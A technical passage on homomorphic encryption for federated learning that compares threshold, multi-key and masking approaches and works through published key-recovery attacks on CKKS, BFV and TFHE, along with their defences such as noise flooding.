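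With threshold decryption, nobody has the whole key. Each client picks its own secret key, and the clients combine their public parts into one public key. The matching secret key is the sum of all the individual ones, which nobody ever computes. In the toy lattice scheme with q = 1000, let two hospitals have the keys 2 and 4, which add up to the old key of 6. The sum of the two encrypted messages was (579, 595):

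- Hospital A computes 579 · 2 = 158 mod 1000.
- Hospital B computes 579 · 4 = 316 mod 1000.
- Adding both to 595 gives 1069, or 69, which means 6.9, the same as with a single key.

This is unsafe as it stands, because anyone who sees 579 and 158 can work out A's key. Each hospital therefore adds noise to its share. A little noise would hide the share but not the noise already in the ciphertext, which an attacker who knows the result can use to help find the key. The added noise is usually about 2^64 times as large as the ciphertext's own, so the modulus has to grow by more than 64 bits. Adding this much noise is called noise flooding, or smudging, and it gives threshold decryption its high overhead.

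Each client could instead generate its own complete key pair without coordinating with the others. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, found that a well-known way of doing this with CKKS and BFV leaks the updates. The toy scheme shows how this can happen. A hospital with its own key of 6 sends the ciphertext (123, 293). To help decrypt the sum, it later publishes 123 · 6 = 738. The aggregator adds 738 to the 293 it already has and gets 1031, or 31, which reveals the hospital's message, 3. Wu and colleagues fix this by adding to each ciphertext an encrypted random mask that disappears only in the joint decryption. The fixed version needs less than twice the time and traffic of the leaky one.

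### Linked keys with less noise

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, September 2026) presents a way to avoid most of the smudging noise, but it works only for sums.

Each client has its own small key s. During setup the clients also exchange random numbers so that each ends up with a share r, and all the shares add up to zero. Client i encrypts its message m under the key s + r. All clients use the same public random value a, so they don't have to send it:

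b_i = −a·(s_i + r_i) + m_i + e_i

The aggregator adds up the b values. To decrypt, each client sends a share in which it removes its original noise e and puts in fresh noise e′ of the same small size:

h_i = a·s_i − e_i + e′_i

A client can do this because it encrypted the message itself and remembers the noise it used. With a public key it couldn't, since part of the noise then comes from the key. In the toy scheme, with a = 123 and the messages 3, 4 and 5 at scale 10:

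| Client | Message | Key s | Share r | Noise e | Sends b | Fresh noise e′ | Sends h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 400 | 1 | 585 | −1 | 244 |
| B | 40 | −1 | 250 | −2 | 411 | 1 | 880 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 350 | 1 | 878 | 1 | 123 |

The b values add up to 874 mod 1000 and the h values to 247. Together they give 1121, or 121 mod 1000, which decodes to 12.1; the correct answer is 12. Applying the attack that broke the independent keys to client A gives 585 + 244 = 829, which is meaningless because A's share of zero still hides the message, and the shares cancel only in the full sum.

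Every ciphertext under the same key needs a new value of *a*, including in later rounds. The security proof covers an aggregator that colludes with all but one of the clients, provided they all follow the protocol.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues compared this with threshold encryption for 32 clients and an update of 16.4 million values, using one processor thread:

| | Linked keys, BFV | Linked keys, CKKS | Threshold, BFV | Threshold, CKKS |
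|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring degree N | 2048 | 2048 | 8192 | 8192 |
| Ciphertext bits per value | 42 | 42 | 240 | 240 |
| Ciphertexts per client | 86 MB | 86 MB | 492 MB | 492 MB |
| Encryption | 2.6 s | 2.5 s | 6.5 s | 12.6 s |
| Adding up | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 2.4 s | 3.1 s |
| Joint decryption | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | 28.8 s | 37.3 s |
| Total | 6.1 s | 6.4 s | 37.7 s | 53.0 s |

The threshold ciphertexts are larger because they consist of two polynomials with a 120-bit modulus, whereas a client with linked keys sends one polynomial with a 42-bit modulus. N = 4096 is not secure enough with a 120-bit modulus, so N has to be 8192.

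The totals exclude network time, which is longer than the time spent on arithmetic. Each client also uploads its decryption shares, which brings the traffic to about 172 MB with linked keys and 737 MB with threshold keys. At 20 megabits per second, the transfer takes just over a minute with linked keys and about five minutes with threshold keys.

The linked-key ciphertexts are also no larger than Paillier's. With 21-bit fields, the same precision as in the BFV test, a Paillier ciphertext with a 2048-bit key holds 97 values at 5.3 bytes each, while the linked-key scheme uses 42 bits, or 5.25 bytes, per value. Paillier therefore has little advantage for a group of hospitals that stays the same from round to round.

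### When clients drop out or join

Hospitals' servers go down, and phones run out of battery all the time. How much a missing client disrupts the round depends on the keys:

| Keys | Who can read one client's update | A client vanishes mid-round | A new client joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | The aggregator with any one client | The others carry on | It gets the shared key |
| Threshold, all must decrypt | Only all clients together | Nobody can decrypt the sum | The clients generate new keys |
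| Threshold, any t of them | The aggregator with any t clients | The others carry on while t remain | The clients generate new keys |
| Independent key pairs, with masks | Nobody else | The aggregator adds up again without it | It publishes its public key |
| Linked keys | Nobody else | The shares of zero don't cancel, so the others redo the setup and upload again | The clients redo the setup |

Clients that share a key also need to know how many updates are in the sum. If hospital C drops out of the Paillier example, the first total is 262. Dividing by 200 and subtracting 1 gives the right average, 0.31, but a hospital that still divides by 300 gets −0.13 and moves its model in the wrong direction. A client that leaves the group still has the shared key, so the remaining clients should switch to a new one.

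Letting any t clients decrypt improves availability but weakens privacy. If any seven of ten hospitals can decrypt, three can be offline, but seven that cooperate with the aggregator can read the other three's updates.

Clients can redo the setup for linked keys quickly. Each client exchanges one random polynomial with every other client, and the computation takes less than a second even with 512 clients. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues suggest repeating the setup every round if clients come and go. This settles who takes part at the start of a round, but a client that disappears after uploading still forces the others to start again.

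### Cancelling masks instead of encrypting

Secure aggregation with masks reaches the same sum without HE. Researchers at Google introduced it to federated learning in 2017, with phones in mind. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, and one of them adds it to its update while the other subtracts it. Let A, B and C have the values 3, 4 and 5, and let the pairs agree on 417 (A and B), 88 (A and C) and 642 (B and C), all modulo 1000:

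- A sends 3 + 417 + 88 = 508.
- B sends 4 − 417 + 642 = 229.
- C sends 5 − 88 − 642 = −725, which is 275.

Each number looks random, but they add up to 1012, which wraps around to 12. In practice, each pair of clients agrees on a short seed and expands it into as many masks as the update needs.

If C drops out, the aggregator has 508 + 229 = 737, which is 7 plus the two masks that C's upload would have cancelled. A and B can reveal those masks, 88 and 642, so that the aggregator can subtract them. But if C was merely slow and its 275 arrives a minute later, the aggregator can add the same masks to it and read C's value. The standard protocol prevents this with an extra personal mask for each client. The clients give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that after the uploads the remaining clients can help the aggregator remove either a client's personal mask or its pairwise masks,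 but never both.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) studies aggregation protocols whose security doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. These protocols have three phases: distributing keys, uploading masked updates and removing leftover masks. Earlier designs fix the number of dropouts in advance and plan the last phase for the worst case. The new scheme adapts that phase to the clients that actually dropped out. The paper also derives lower bounds on the traffic and randomness that any such scheme needs.

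Masking requires smaller uploads because a masked value only has to be as long as the sum. In Morona-Mínguez and colleagues' BFV test, the sum is 21 bits long, so a client would upload 43 MB, half as much as with linked keys. With 32 clients, each has to generate 31 masks per value, or about 1.3 GB of pseudorandom data per round, which takes a modern processor a second or two. Linked keys work similarly, since their shares of zero are also masks that cancel. These shares hide the keys instead of the data, so the clients can reuse them from round to round.

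Masking and HE differ mainly in who learns the sum. With masks, the aggregator sees the average in plaintext every round. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues trace this to sensor networks, for which cryptographers first defined secure aggregation. In those networks, the collector needs the total and the sensors don't. In federated learning, the clients need the average to continue training, and the aggregator doesn't have to see it. HE can hide the average from the aggregator, which matters if an outside company runs the server, because each average leaks some information about the data.

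Masks are the natural choice for millions of phones, because the company that runs the server usually wants the model anyway, and a phone can't be relied on to stay online until the decryption. A dozen hospitals that hire a cloud provider have more reason to use HE.

### Encrypting fewer values

Clients can also send less data. HEAL-FL, a system by Ahmed and colleagues, does this for models that clients train from scratch, where methods such as LoRA are unsuitable because every weight has to change. It splits each weight matrix W into a basis V, which all clients share, and a smaller matrix of coefficients, W·V. In a normal round, a client encrypts only the coefficients.

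The basis slowly goes out of date, so every fifth round the clients also send an encrypted matrix, Wᵀ(W·V). The aggregator, which only ever performs addition, sums these matrices, and each client calculates the same new basis from the decrypted total.

Each of the largest layers of ResNet-18, flattened into a matrix, has 512 rows and 4608 columns, or 2.36 million weights. With a basis of 256 columns, there are 131,072 coefficients, and the matrix for the new basis has 1.18 million values. Over five rounds, a client encrypts the coefficients every round and the matrix once, which comes to 1.8 million values instead of 11.8 million, or 84% fewer. Ahmed and colleagues report reductions of 82% to 83% across whole models.

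The saving in time is much smaller, because the clients still have to train, and they need more rounds since the compression loses information. With ten clients on small Jetson computers and a 2 MB/s uplink, training finished 5% to 31% sooner under CKKS and up to 39% sooner under Paillier. The speed-up would also be smaller if the full updates used packed Paillier or smaller CKKS parameters. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.9 points lower than with full updates, although Ahmed and colleagues write that it doesn't suffer. The largest loss was on CIFAR-100 with unevenly divided data, where accuracy fell from 70.2% to 68.3%.

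*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cuts the number of rounds to one to protect privacy. It cites an attack that identifies 25.3% of the training records, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, when the attacker can combine a client's updates from many rounds. With a single snapshot, the attack identifies 0.18%.

In HE-OFT, each client fine-tunes a public model on its own data by training a small LoRA adapter and a classifier head, the final matrix that turns the model's internal numbers into one score per class. The client keeps the adapter and sends only the change in the head, encrypted. The aggregator combines these changes class by class, so a hospital with most of the examples of a disease has the most influence on how the head scores that disease. The clients jointly hold a threshold key and never decrypt the combined head. To classify a new record, a client runs the public model locally,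 encrypts the internal numbers and sends them to the server, which applies the encrypted head and picks the highest score under encryption. The other clients help convert the answer so that only the asking client can read it.

The tests used ten clients whose data covered very different classes. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Classes | One client alone | HE-OFT | Merged model, decrypted | All data pooled |
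|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 4 | 47.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 92.1 |
| TREC | 6 | 40.0 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 96.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 45.1 | 78.9 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 24.9 | 68.6 | 76.0 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 19.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 89.3 |

All 32 encrypted answers that Kanpak and colleagues checked matched the plaintext ones, so the encryption itself changes nothing here. Most of the gap to pooled training comes from splitting the data so unevenly and merging only once. Keeping the adapters private and the head encrypted adds another 3 to 14 points to the gap.

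Building the model takes little traffic. Each client uploads 12 to 44 MiB, after a one-time setup of 344 MiB, and the aggregator's main calculation takes about four seconds. Using the model is slow. On one processor core, one answer takes 443 seconds with four classes and 1,713 seconds with a hundred. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a GPU would reduce this to between 56 and 255 seconds. Almost all of the time is spent finding the highest score under encryption. Returning the scores themselves would take 2.6 seconds, but a client could then reconstruct the whole head from 769 answers.

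Choosing whether clients should use the head with or without their own adapters is another one-time step. With 20 clients and 100 classes, it took two hours and 145 GiB of traffic.

The implementation also adds far less smudging noise than its security proof assumes. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that the full amount would have overwhelmed the result at the precision they used.

HE-OFT makes sense only if no member is allowed to hold the finished model, for example because the model counts as regulated data. Hospitals that are willing to let every member have the model will get better accuracy from ordinary encrypted rounds.

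Two other systems are at opposite ends of the range in how much they encrypt. POSEIDON keeps the whole training encrypted. Kanpak and colleagues cite 5,283 seconds for a small image network with ten parties, and an extrapolated 175 hours with fifty. SHE-LoRA fine-tunes large language models and encrypts only a small part of each update, sending the rest in plaintext. For Llama 3.1 70B, it encrypts 0.125% of the parameters, which still takes 242 seconds and 386 MB per update. Its clients all share one key.

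### Encrypted aggregation in industry

HE is the usual way to protect updates in federated learning between organisations, according to *FLASHE* (2021). The participants, typically banks or hospitals, keep their records in-house and encrypt the model updates they send to the aggregator. The best-documented industrial platform is FATE, an open-source system that the Chinese online bank WeBank started. FLASHE's own HE scheme runs as a plug-in for FATE. It replaces public-key encryption with faster encryption that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, and it adds at most 6% to the training time and nothing to the traffic.

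It is hard to find out which institutions routinely run encrypted aggregation, and with what settings. A platform that supports homomorphic encryption may not have it switched on, and "encrypted" in a product description may refer only to the connection. A hospital invited to join such a project should ask which values leave its network in plaintext, how long the keys are, who holds the secret key, and whether the aggregator receives the decrypted average.

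## Check the security definition against who sees the decrypted results

A library's claim of 128-bit security normally refers to IND-CPA, the standard definition, in which an attacker who can encrypt any message still can't tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. That definition doesn't cover an attacker who also sees decrypted results. Under CKKS, one such result can be enough to compute the secret key, so the designer has to know who besides the key holder will see them.

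### The IND-CPA game

Cryptographers state the definition as a game between an attacker and a challenger:

1. The challenger generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key and the evaluation keys.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length, say 3 and 4.
3. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts 3 for heads or 4 for tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker does any calculation that finishes in a realistic time, then guesses the coin.

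In the IND-CPA definition, an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Because the attacker picks both messages, the guarantee holds even against someone who already knows almost everything about the data. For example, a provider that knows a discharge note is one of two drafts can't tell from the ciphertext which one the hospital sent.

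### When IND-CPA is enough

In the hospital's triage service, the provider receives ciphertexts and evaluation keys and sends back a ciphertext. It might run the agreed model, run a different one, or keep copies and study them for years. The attacker in the IND-CPA game could do all of this too, so if any of it revealed something about a note, the same calculation would win the game. A misbehaving provider can return a wrong label, and the hospital may act on it, but the provider learns nothing because no information flows back to it. *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, by Cheon, Choe and colleagues, states that IND-CPA suffices if only the party that encrypts the secret data and the holder of the decryption key can access the decrypted results.

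A client can easily break this condition by accident, because one that decrypts nonsense will naturally ask the server to run the calculation again. Stehlé, a co-author of that paper, gives this example in slides on the subject. From the request, the server learns that one particular ciphertext decrypted to something odd. That is only one bit of information, but an attacker who collects enough such bits can work out the key. The hospital can limit the damage by never letting its software resend a note automatically when a label looks wrong, and by changing its key whenever it reports a fault.

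### Computing the key from one approximate result

The problem is much worse if the client shares the decrypted result itself. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed this for CKKS, where decryption returns the message plus the noise.

Single numbers are enough to show the attack. Let the modulus be 97 and the secret key 5. The client encrypts 40 with a = 23 and noise 2:

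b = −23 · 5 + 40 + 2 = −73 = 24 mod 97

The server holds the ciphertext (23, 24). The client decrypts it, gets 24 + 23 · 5 = 139 = 42 mod 97, and publishes 42 as a good approximation of 40. Now the server knows every number in the equation 42 = 24 + 23 · s except s:

s = (42 − 24)/23 = 18 · 38 = 684 = 5 mod 97

Dividing by 23 is the same as multiplying by 38, because 23 · 38 = 874 = 1 mod 97. The noise protects the key only while the noise is secret, and the published 42 includes it. If the client had published the exact result, 40, the same calculation would have given 16 · 38 = 608 = 26 mod 97, which is the wrong key. In this tiny example the server could try every likely noise value, but a real ciphertext has a separate error in each of its thousands of coefficients, so there are too many combinations to try.

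The division works the same way with polynomials in place of single numbers, and for the moduli that most libraries use, one ciphertext and its decrypted result are usually enough. But the client sees the values in the slots, which the library has converted from the polynomial's coefficients using floating-point arithmetic. The attacker has to convert them back, and the simple attack works only if rounding restores every coefficient exactly.

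Li and Micciancio computed variances, logistic functions and exponentials on 32,768 encrypted values in the libraries HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. For most settings, they recovered the key in all 100 runs, within seconds. For variances, some runs failed, but only with a 50-bit scale and inputs of 64 or more. More accurate libraries were easier to attack because accurate decryption makes the coefficients easier to restore. The libraries correctly implemented a scheme that meets IND-CPA, but that definition is too weak when an attacker can see decrypted results.

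The paper's example is a medical data service. Several hospitals encrypt patient records under one public key and upload them to a cloud, which computes statistics for investigators. A third party with the secret key decrypts each answer. Even if the service checks that each statistic reveals nothing about any single patient, the last digits of one statistic could give an investigator the secret key, and with it every hospital's records.

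### A definition that includes decrypted results

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The challenger again flips a coin at the start, and the attacker again has to guess it. Before guessing, the attacker can make three kinds of request, in any order:

- Encrypt. The attacker submits a pair of messages, and the challenger encrypts the left one for heads or the right one for tails. The side stays the same throughout the game.
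- Evaluate. The attacker names a function and some earlier ciphertexts. The challenger runs the function on them and returns the resulting ciphertext. It also notes what the result should be for the left messages and for the right ones.
- Decrypt. The attacker names one of these ciphertexts. The challenger decrypts it only if the left and right results are the same.

Without the last condition, the attacker could win simply by asking the challenger to decrypt its first ciphertext. Suppose it submits the pairs (3, 4) and (4, 3) and asks for the sum. The result is 7 on both sides, so the challenger has to decrypt it. An exact scheme returns 7, which the attacker already knew. CKKS may return 6.9, with an error that depends on the noise and the key.

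The attacker in this game chooses inputs and calculations, observes the computation, and reads the decrypted results, but it never alters a ciphertext or makes up its own. Defending against attackers who submit forged ciphertexts requires other tools.

A scheme that is secure after an attacker sees a few decrypted results may not be secure after many. For any fixed number k of at least two, Li and Micciancio constructed an artificial scheme that stays secure after k results and breaks completely after k + 1. It splits the key into k + 1 pieces and hides one in the error of each result.

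### Which deployments need the stronger definition

The stronger definition matters whenever someone without the key can see both a ciphertext and its decrypted result, as in the medical data service. *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, by Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, gives the example of federated learning in which the clients eventually publish the model. The aggregator has the ciphertexts because it computed the encrypted averages, and it can see the results once the clients publish the model.

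The toy scheme with modulus 1000 from the beginning shows how this goes wrong. The server added two ciphertexts to get (579, 595), and the key holder decrypted the sum to 69, meaning 6.9. If the clients publish 6.9, the aggregator computes

s = (69 − 595)/579 = 474 · 19 = 9006 = 6 mod 1000

which is the secret key. If all the clients share that key, the aggregator can then decrypt every individual update that it has kept from that round and earlier ones. Hospitals that keep their model to themselves don't have this problem at first. They get it when they publish the model, even if that happens years later.

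Clients often publish fewer digits than they decrypted. A model released with 16-bit weights lacks many of the digits that the simple attack uses. This rounding makes the attack harder, but clients shouldn't rely on it without a proof.

Sharing only a label is much safer than sharing scores. If the triage workstation turns the decrypted scores into "urgent" or "not urgent" and forwards only that label, the CKKS noise can change what it sends only when the scores are nearly tied. CKKS then behaves much like an exact scheme, and the remaining risk depends on how often the noise changes the label.

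### How rare errors break the exact schemes

Li and Micciancio proved that the two definitions are equivalent for an exact scheme. An attacker who knows the inputs and the calculation can work out the result, so seeing it decrypted tells them nothing new. The proof applies fully to Paillier, which has no noise and always decrypts to the correct sum modulo n. A group that adds updates with Paillier can therefore publish its model without endangering the key.

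BFV, BGV and TFHE return the exact result only while the noise stays below a limit. Library developers choose parameters that nearly always keep it there, because ruling out errors completely would slow every operation. The security proof assumes that errors are so rare that an attacker will never see one. In 2024 two groups showed that this assumption fails for widely used libraries.

Cheon and colleagues attacked BFV by adding a ciphertext to itself. Take a modulus of 1024, messages from 0 to 15 and a scale of 64, again with the key s = 5 and a = 23. An encryption of 0 with noise 3 has b = −115 + 3 = −112 = 912 mod 1024. The attacker asks for this ciphertext to be doubled six times. The message is still 0, but the noise is now 3 · 64 = 192. Decryption divides by the scale and gives the attacker 3, the original noise. The attacker can then compute the key as s = (3 − 912)/23 = 115/23 = 5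 mod 1024.

The library allows this because it underestimates the noise. When a server adds 64 independent ciphertexts, their errors partly cancel, and the total grows only about √64 = 8 times, to 24. That is below 32, where decryption starts to round to the wrong number. Copies of one ciphertext all have the same error, so the total grows 64 times. In OpenFHE, with N = 4096 and a 60-bit modulus, 44 doublings and one decryption were enough to recover the key, although the library's noise formula put the chance of a wrong result at practically zero.

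The attack by Checri and colleagues requires only knowing whether each decrypted result is right or wrong. Suppose the modulus is 1024 and the message is a single bit, so that an encryption of 0 decrypts to 1 once the noise reaches 256. The attacker multiplies a ciphertext by increasing numbers and finds that it still decrypts to 0 when multiplied by 85 but decrypts to 1 when multiplied by 86. The absolute value of the noise is between 256/86 = 2.98 and 256/85 = 3.01, so it is 3. Once the attacker has compared signs between ciphertexts, each noise value gives an equation for the key, and enough of these equations reveal it.

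Their attack worked on almost every library they tried, on an ordinary laptop:

| Library and scheme | Dimension | Decrypted results needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 4096 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| SEAL, BGV | 4096 | 661,647 | 52 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 8192 | 3,357,143 | 19 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 8192 | 1,690,360 | 18 min 30 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 4096 | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
| TFHElib, TFHE | 630 to 1024 | 131,783 to 223,098 | Under half a second |
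| HElib, BGV | 8096 | – | Attack failed |

HElib resisted because it keeps an upper bound on the noise of each ciphertext and refuses to decrypt when the bound gets too high.

The requirement in the third column limits this attack in practice. Few clients will reveal the outcome of half a million decryptions, though an automated service that retries on every error might. The attack on BFV by Cheon and colleagues needs only one decrypted result, but it must come from an unusual calculation that the attacker chose. That is plausible on a platform where outsiders submit queries, but unlikely when a hospital runs one fixed model.

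Their attack on TFHE is further from practice. A TFHE bootstrap starts by rounding the numbers in the ciphertext to a coarser grid, and anyone can compute the rounding errors. The secret key is a list of zeros and ones, and only the errors at positions where the key has a 1 affect the result. A bootstrap fails mostly when those errors push in the same direction, so the attacker averages the rounding errors over many failures. The average is clearly nonzero at positions where the key has a 1 and close to zero elsewhere.

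Cheon and colleagues recovered the whole key for the default settings of the library TFHE-rs from 256 simulated bootstrapping failures. Those settings produce a failure about once in 2^40 bootstraps, which would take one processor thread over 300 years to run, so collecting 256 real failures would take around 90,000 processor-years. They ran the attack on real failures only with parameters they had changed to fail 1% of the time. Other software used less cautious settings. They put the failure rate of Concrete's Python version at around 2^-17, which means a failure every 22 minutes at 10 milliseconds per bootstrap.

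Sharing decrypted results increases an attacker's advantage by at most roughly the failure probability times the number of results shared. With a failure probability of 2^-40 and a million shared results, the increase is at most about one in a million. At 2^-128, it is negligible for any realistic number of results.

Lowering the failure probability to 2^-128 slows the computation. According to Checri and colleagues, a TFHE bootstrap takes 60 milliseconds at 2^-128, compared with 40 at 2^-80. For BFV in OpenFHE with four multiplications in a row, the modulus grows from 240 to 289 bits and each multiplication takes 35% longer. At some depths the larger modulus no longer fits the ring dimension N, so N has to double and multiplication becomes three to four times slower.

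Even a negligible failure probability doesn't protect every design. Relaxed functional bootstrapping, published in 2024, loosens the usual requirements on a bootstrap and runs orders of magnitude faster. In *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) recovered the key from every existing version within ten minutes, and from some within one. They also found a general fix, a new rounding method that adds almost no computation and stops all known attacks of this type. Designers using a fast new bootstrapping method should check whether its implementation includes this fix. Liu, Wang and Fisch also argue that some applications need a still stronger definition, IND-CPA-D with randomness, even against attackers who only watch.

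### Hiding the error under more noise

CKKS results always contain an error, so lowering the failure rate doesn't help. The standard defence is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. In the example with modulus 97, the client might add 9 and publish 51 instead of 42. The server's calculation then gives (51 − 24)/23 = 27 · 38 = 1026 = 56 mod 97, which is not the key, but the published result is off by 11 instead of 2.

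Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, proved that flooding works if the noise is far larger than the CKKS error. The proof compares two ways of answering the attacker. The first decrypts the ciphertext and adds the flooding noise, as a real client would. The second adds the same kind of noise to the exact result, which the attacker could compute alone. The answers differ only by the small CKKS error, which the flooding noise hides, so no one can tell them apart. Since the second way doesn't use the secret key, the first can't reveal it.

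The usual 128-bit security requires about 75 bits of extra noise. Li and colleagues argue that 45 bits are enough if the designer accepts a 2^-64 chance of a successful attack, regardless of the attacker's computing power. They also show an attack that works when the noise is substantially smaller, so it can't be reduced much further. Fitting the noise to the measured error in each ciphertext would save some noise, but they prove it insecure because the amount of noise then depends on the secret.

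In the CKKS setting with a 38-bit scale, the error took up about 16 bits. Flooding adds 45 bits, so the error would take up about 61 and the result would be lost. Keeping 20 accurate bits requires a scale of about 81 bits. Every level needs the larger scale because each rescaling adds its own rounding error. For the network with five levels, the modulus grows from 320 bits to about 600, which requires raising N from 16,384 to 32,768. A fresh ciphertext then takes about 4.1 MB instead of 1.06 MB.

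### The dispute over average-case noise

The proof by Li and colleagues fits the flooding noise to the worst error that the calculation could produce. Libraries prefer the error they expect on average, because it is much smaller. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, attacked OpenFHE through this gap. (This is a different Guo from the one who tested gradient inversion.)

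The attacker again adds a ciphertext to itself. Suppose its noise is 3 and the attacker doubles it 20 times, which sums 1,048,576 copies. The real noise is then 3,145,728, but a library that treats the copies as independent estimates only √1,048,576 · 3 = 3072. If the library floods with 100 times its estimate, it adds noise of around 300,000. The attacker sees 3,445,728, divides by 1,048,576 and gets 3.29. Rounding gives the original noise, 3, and the key follows as before. More flooding only delays the attack, because each further doubling doubles the real noise but raises the estimate by a factor of only about 1.4.

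Against OpenFHE, Guo and colleagues used 57 doublings and one shared result. The attack took just over a minute and succeeded in all 100 trials. They had to build the library with 128-bit arithmetic, which isn't the default, for the doublings to fit. Seeding the flooding noise from the ciphertext, as HElib does so that repeated decryptions can't be averaged, didn't stop the attack.

In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues replied that the attack misuses OpenFHE, a library several of them develop. One of them, Micciancio, co-discovered the original attack. In their view, adding a million different ciphertexts and adding a million copies of one ciphertext are different programs. OpenFHE asks the user to estimate the noise for the program that will actually run, but the attack used an estimate for one program and ran the other. They also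 point out that one of the attacks on BFV in OpenFHE used hand-picked parameters instead of those the library would have generated.

They propose an application-aware version of the definitions. Key generation takes an additional input, a description of the allowed programs and the allowed range of their inputs, such as "the sum of up to 1,000 separately encrypted values between −1 and 1". The attacker in the game may choose only from that description. Within these limits, an exact scheme that meets IND-CPA also meets IND-CPA-D, and so does CKKS with flooding noise fitted to the application. In practice this takes two phases:

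- Before the real keys exist, the designer runs the program on representative inputs, estimates the noise and sets the parameters.
- In operation, the client that encrypts checks that its inputs are in range, the server checks that the program is on the list, and the key holder may check the noise before releasing a result.

The two groups disagree about how much freedom the attacker has. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker who can choose inputs and programs will choose bad ones, so a noise estimate that assumes otherwise contradicts IND-CPA-D. Alexandru and colleagues reply that full IND-CPA-D, which covers every program a key could run, often requires impractically large parameters, and that even a worst-case noise estimate for one program wouldn't be enough for all the others.

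Both are right about different deployments. A hospital that runs one fixed model and releases its scores can describe that application exactly, and larger parameters would not protect it any better against a provider that runs the agreed program. The application-aware approach is limited when the provider might run something else. The key holder can't tell which program produced a ciphertext, so a provider that secretly runs the doubling program gets around the list. Most libraries also don't enforce the list and rely on the user to follow it. Alexandru and colleagues acknowledge that software can reduce the risk of misuse but can't rule it out, and that range checks are hard when inputs arrive in separate encryption calls.

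*Achieving CPAD security for BFV* (Bultel, Checri and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that is meant to take this burden off the user. It tracks which ciphertexts depend on each other, so it can use the smaller average-case estimate for independent ones and the worst case for the rest. It then adds smudging noise and sets the parameters automatically. The framework covers only BFV, but its tracking addresses the weakness that the doubling attacks exploit.

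### Getting by with less flooding noise

Two recent results bear on how much accuracy flooding has to cost.

Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, uses the fresh rounding error that rescaling leaves in a CKKS ciphertext. This error depends linearly on the secret key, so seeing it amounts to getting a noisy hint about the key. HintLWE is the learning-with-errors problem with such hints added, and Ogilvie uses it to show that the key stays safe with far less noise flooding. In many practical settings where the rounding error is the largest error, losing two more bits of precision is enough.

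That figure is for security against key recovery, a weaker guarantee than IND-CPA-D because an attacker who can't find the key might still learn something about a message. For a client that wants to release scores from a neural network, the difference between two bits and 45 may still determine whether flooding is practical. Ogilvie also gives a way of adding noise that, unlike the one in the earlier proof, doesn't depend on the number of shared results.

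The earlier proof's dependence on that number is milder than it might be. Each shared result gives the attacker a little more to work with, and simply adding up these small gains would mean that 10,000 results need 10,000 times as much noise as one. A more careful argument treats them like steps at right angles, where 10,000 steps of length 1 lead only 100 units away. With k shared results, messages of n coefficients and flooding noise γ times the error bound, the attacker's extra chance of winning is at most

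√(k·n)/(2γ)

Releasing 10,000 results therefore takes 100 times as much noise as releasing one, which loses about 6.6 bits of precision instead of 13.3.

The bound was already known, but proofs of this kind are easy to get subtly wrong, especially when the attacker chooses each request after seeing the last answer. In August 2026, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues checked a proof of it with the proof assistant Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before (*Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*). The theorem assumes that the scheme's error bound never fails. They haven't yet proved that CKKS meets the theorem's assumptions, so they don't endorse any particular parameters. A designer can trust the formula but still has to supply a sound error bound, which was the issue in the dispute over OpenFHE.

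### Threshold decryption always needs the stronger definition

When several clients hold shares of one key, every decryption reveals the result to parties who don't have the whole key. They usually have the ciphertext too, since they need it to compute their partial decryptions. Cheon and colleagues prove that any IND-CPA-D attack on the underlying scheme carries over to its threshold version. The clients therefore face this risk at every decryption, while a single key holder faces it only when sharing results.

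The smudging noise that each client adds to its share also stops these attacks if there is enough of it. Checri and colleagues tested the threshold version of BFV in Lattigo with five parties. Version 5 of the library has a default smudging noise of about 3, no larger than the noise in a fresh ciphertext. With that default, they recovered the joint key in 18 minutes. The library's examples suggest a noise of 2^30, but an attacker can still pick out the ciphertexts whose original noise happened to be zero, each of which gives an exact equation for the key. This takes about 50 times as many ciphertexts and remains practical.

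Smudging noise has to grow with the ciphertext's noise and the target security level, so a fixed amount isn't enough. For BFV with five parties, Checri and colleagues found that this made multiplications 1.1 to 4.3 times slower. They consider CKKS a poor fit for threshold decryption because it doesn't separate the smudging noise from the message, and with ordinary 64-bit values the noise would obscure the result. A much larger scale can avoid this, but it adds the overhead worked out above for flooding.

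A group evaluating a threshold product should ask how large the smudging noise is, how the software computes it, and whether a user can switch it off, as older versions of Lattigo allowed.

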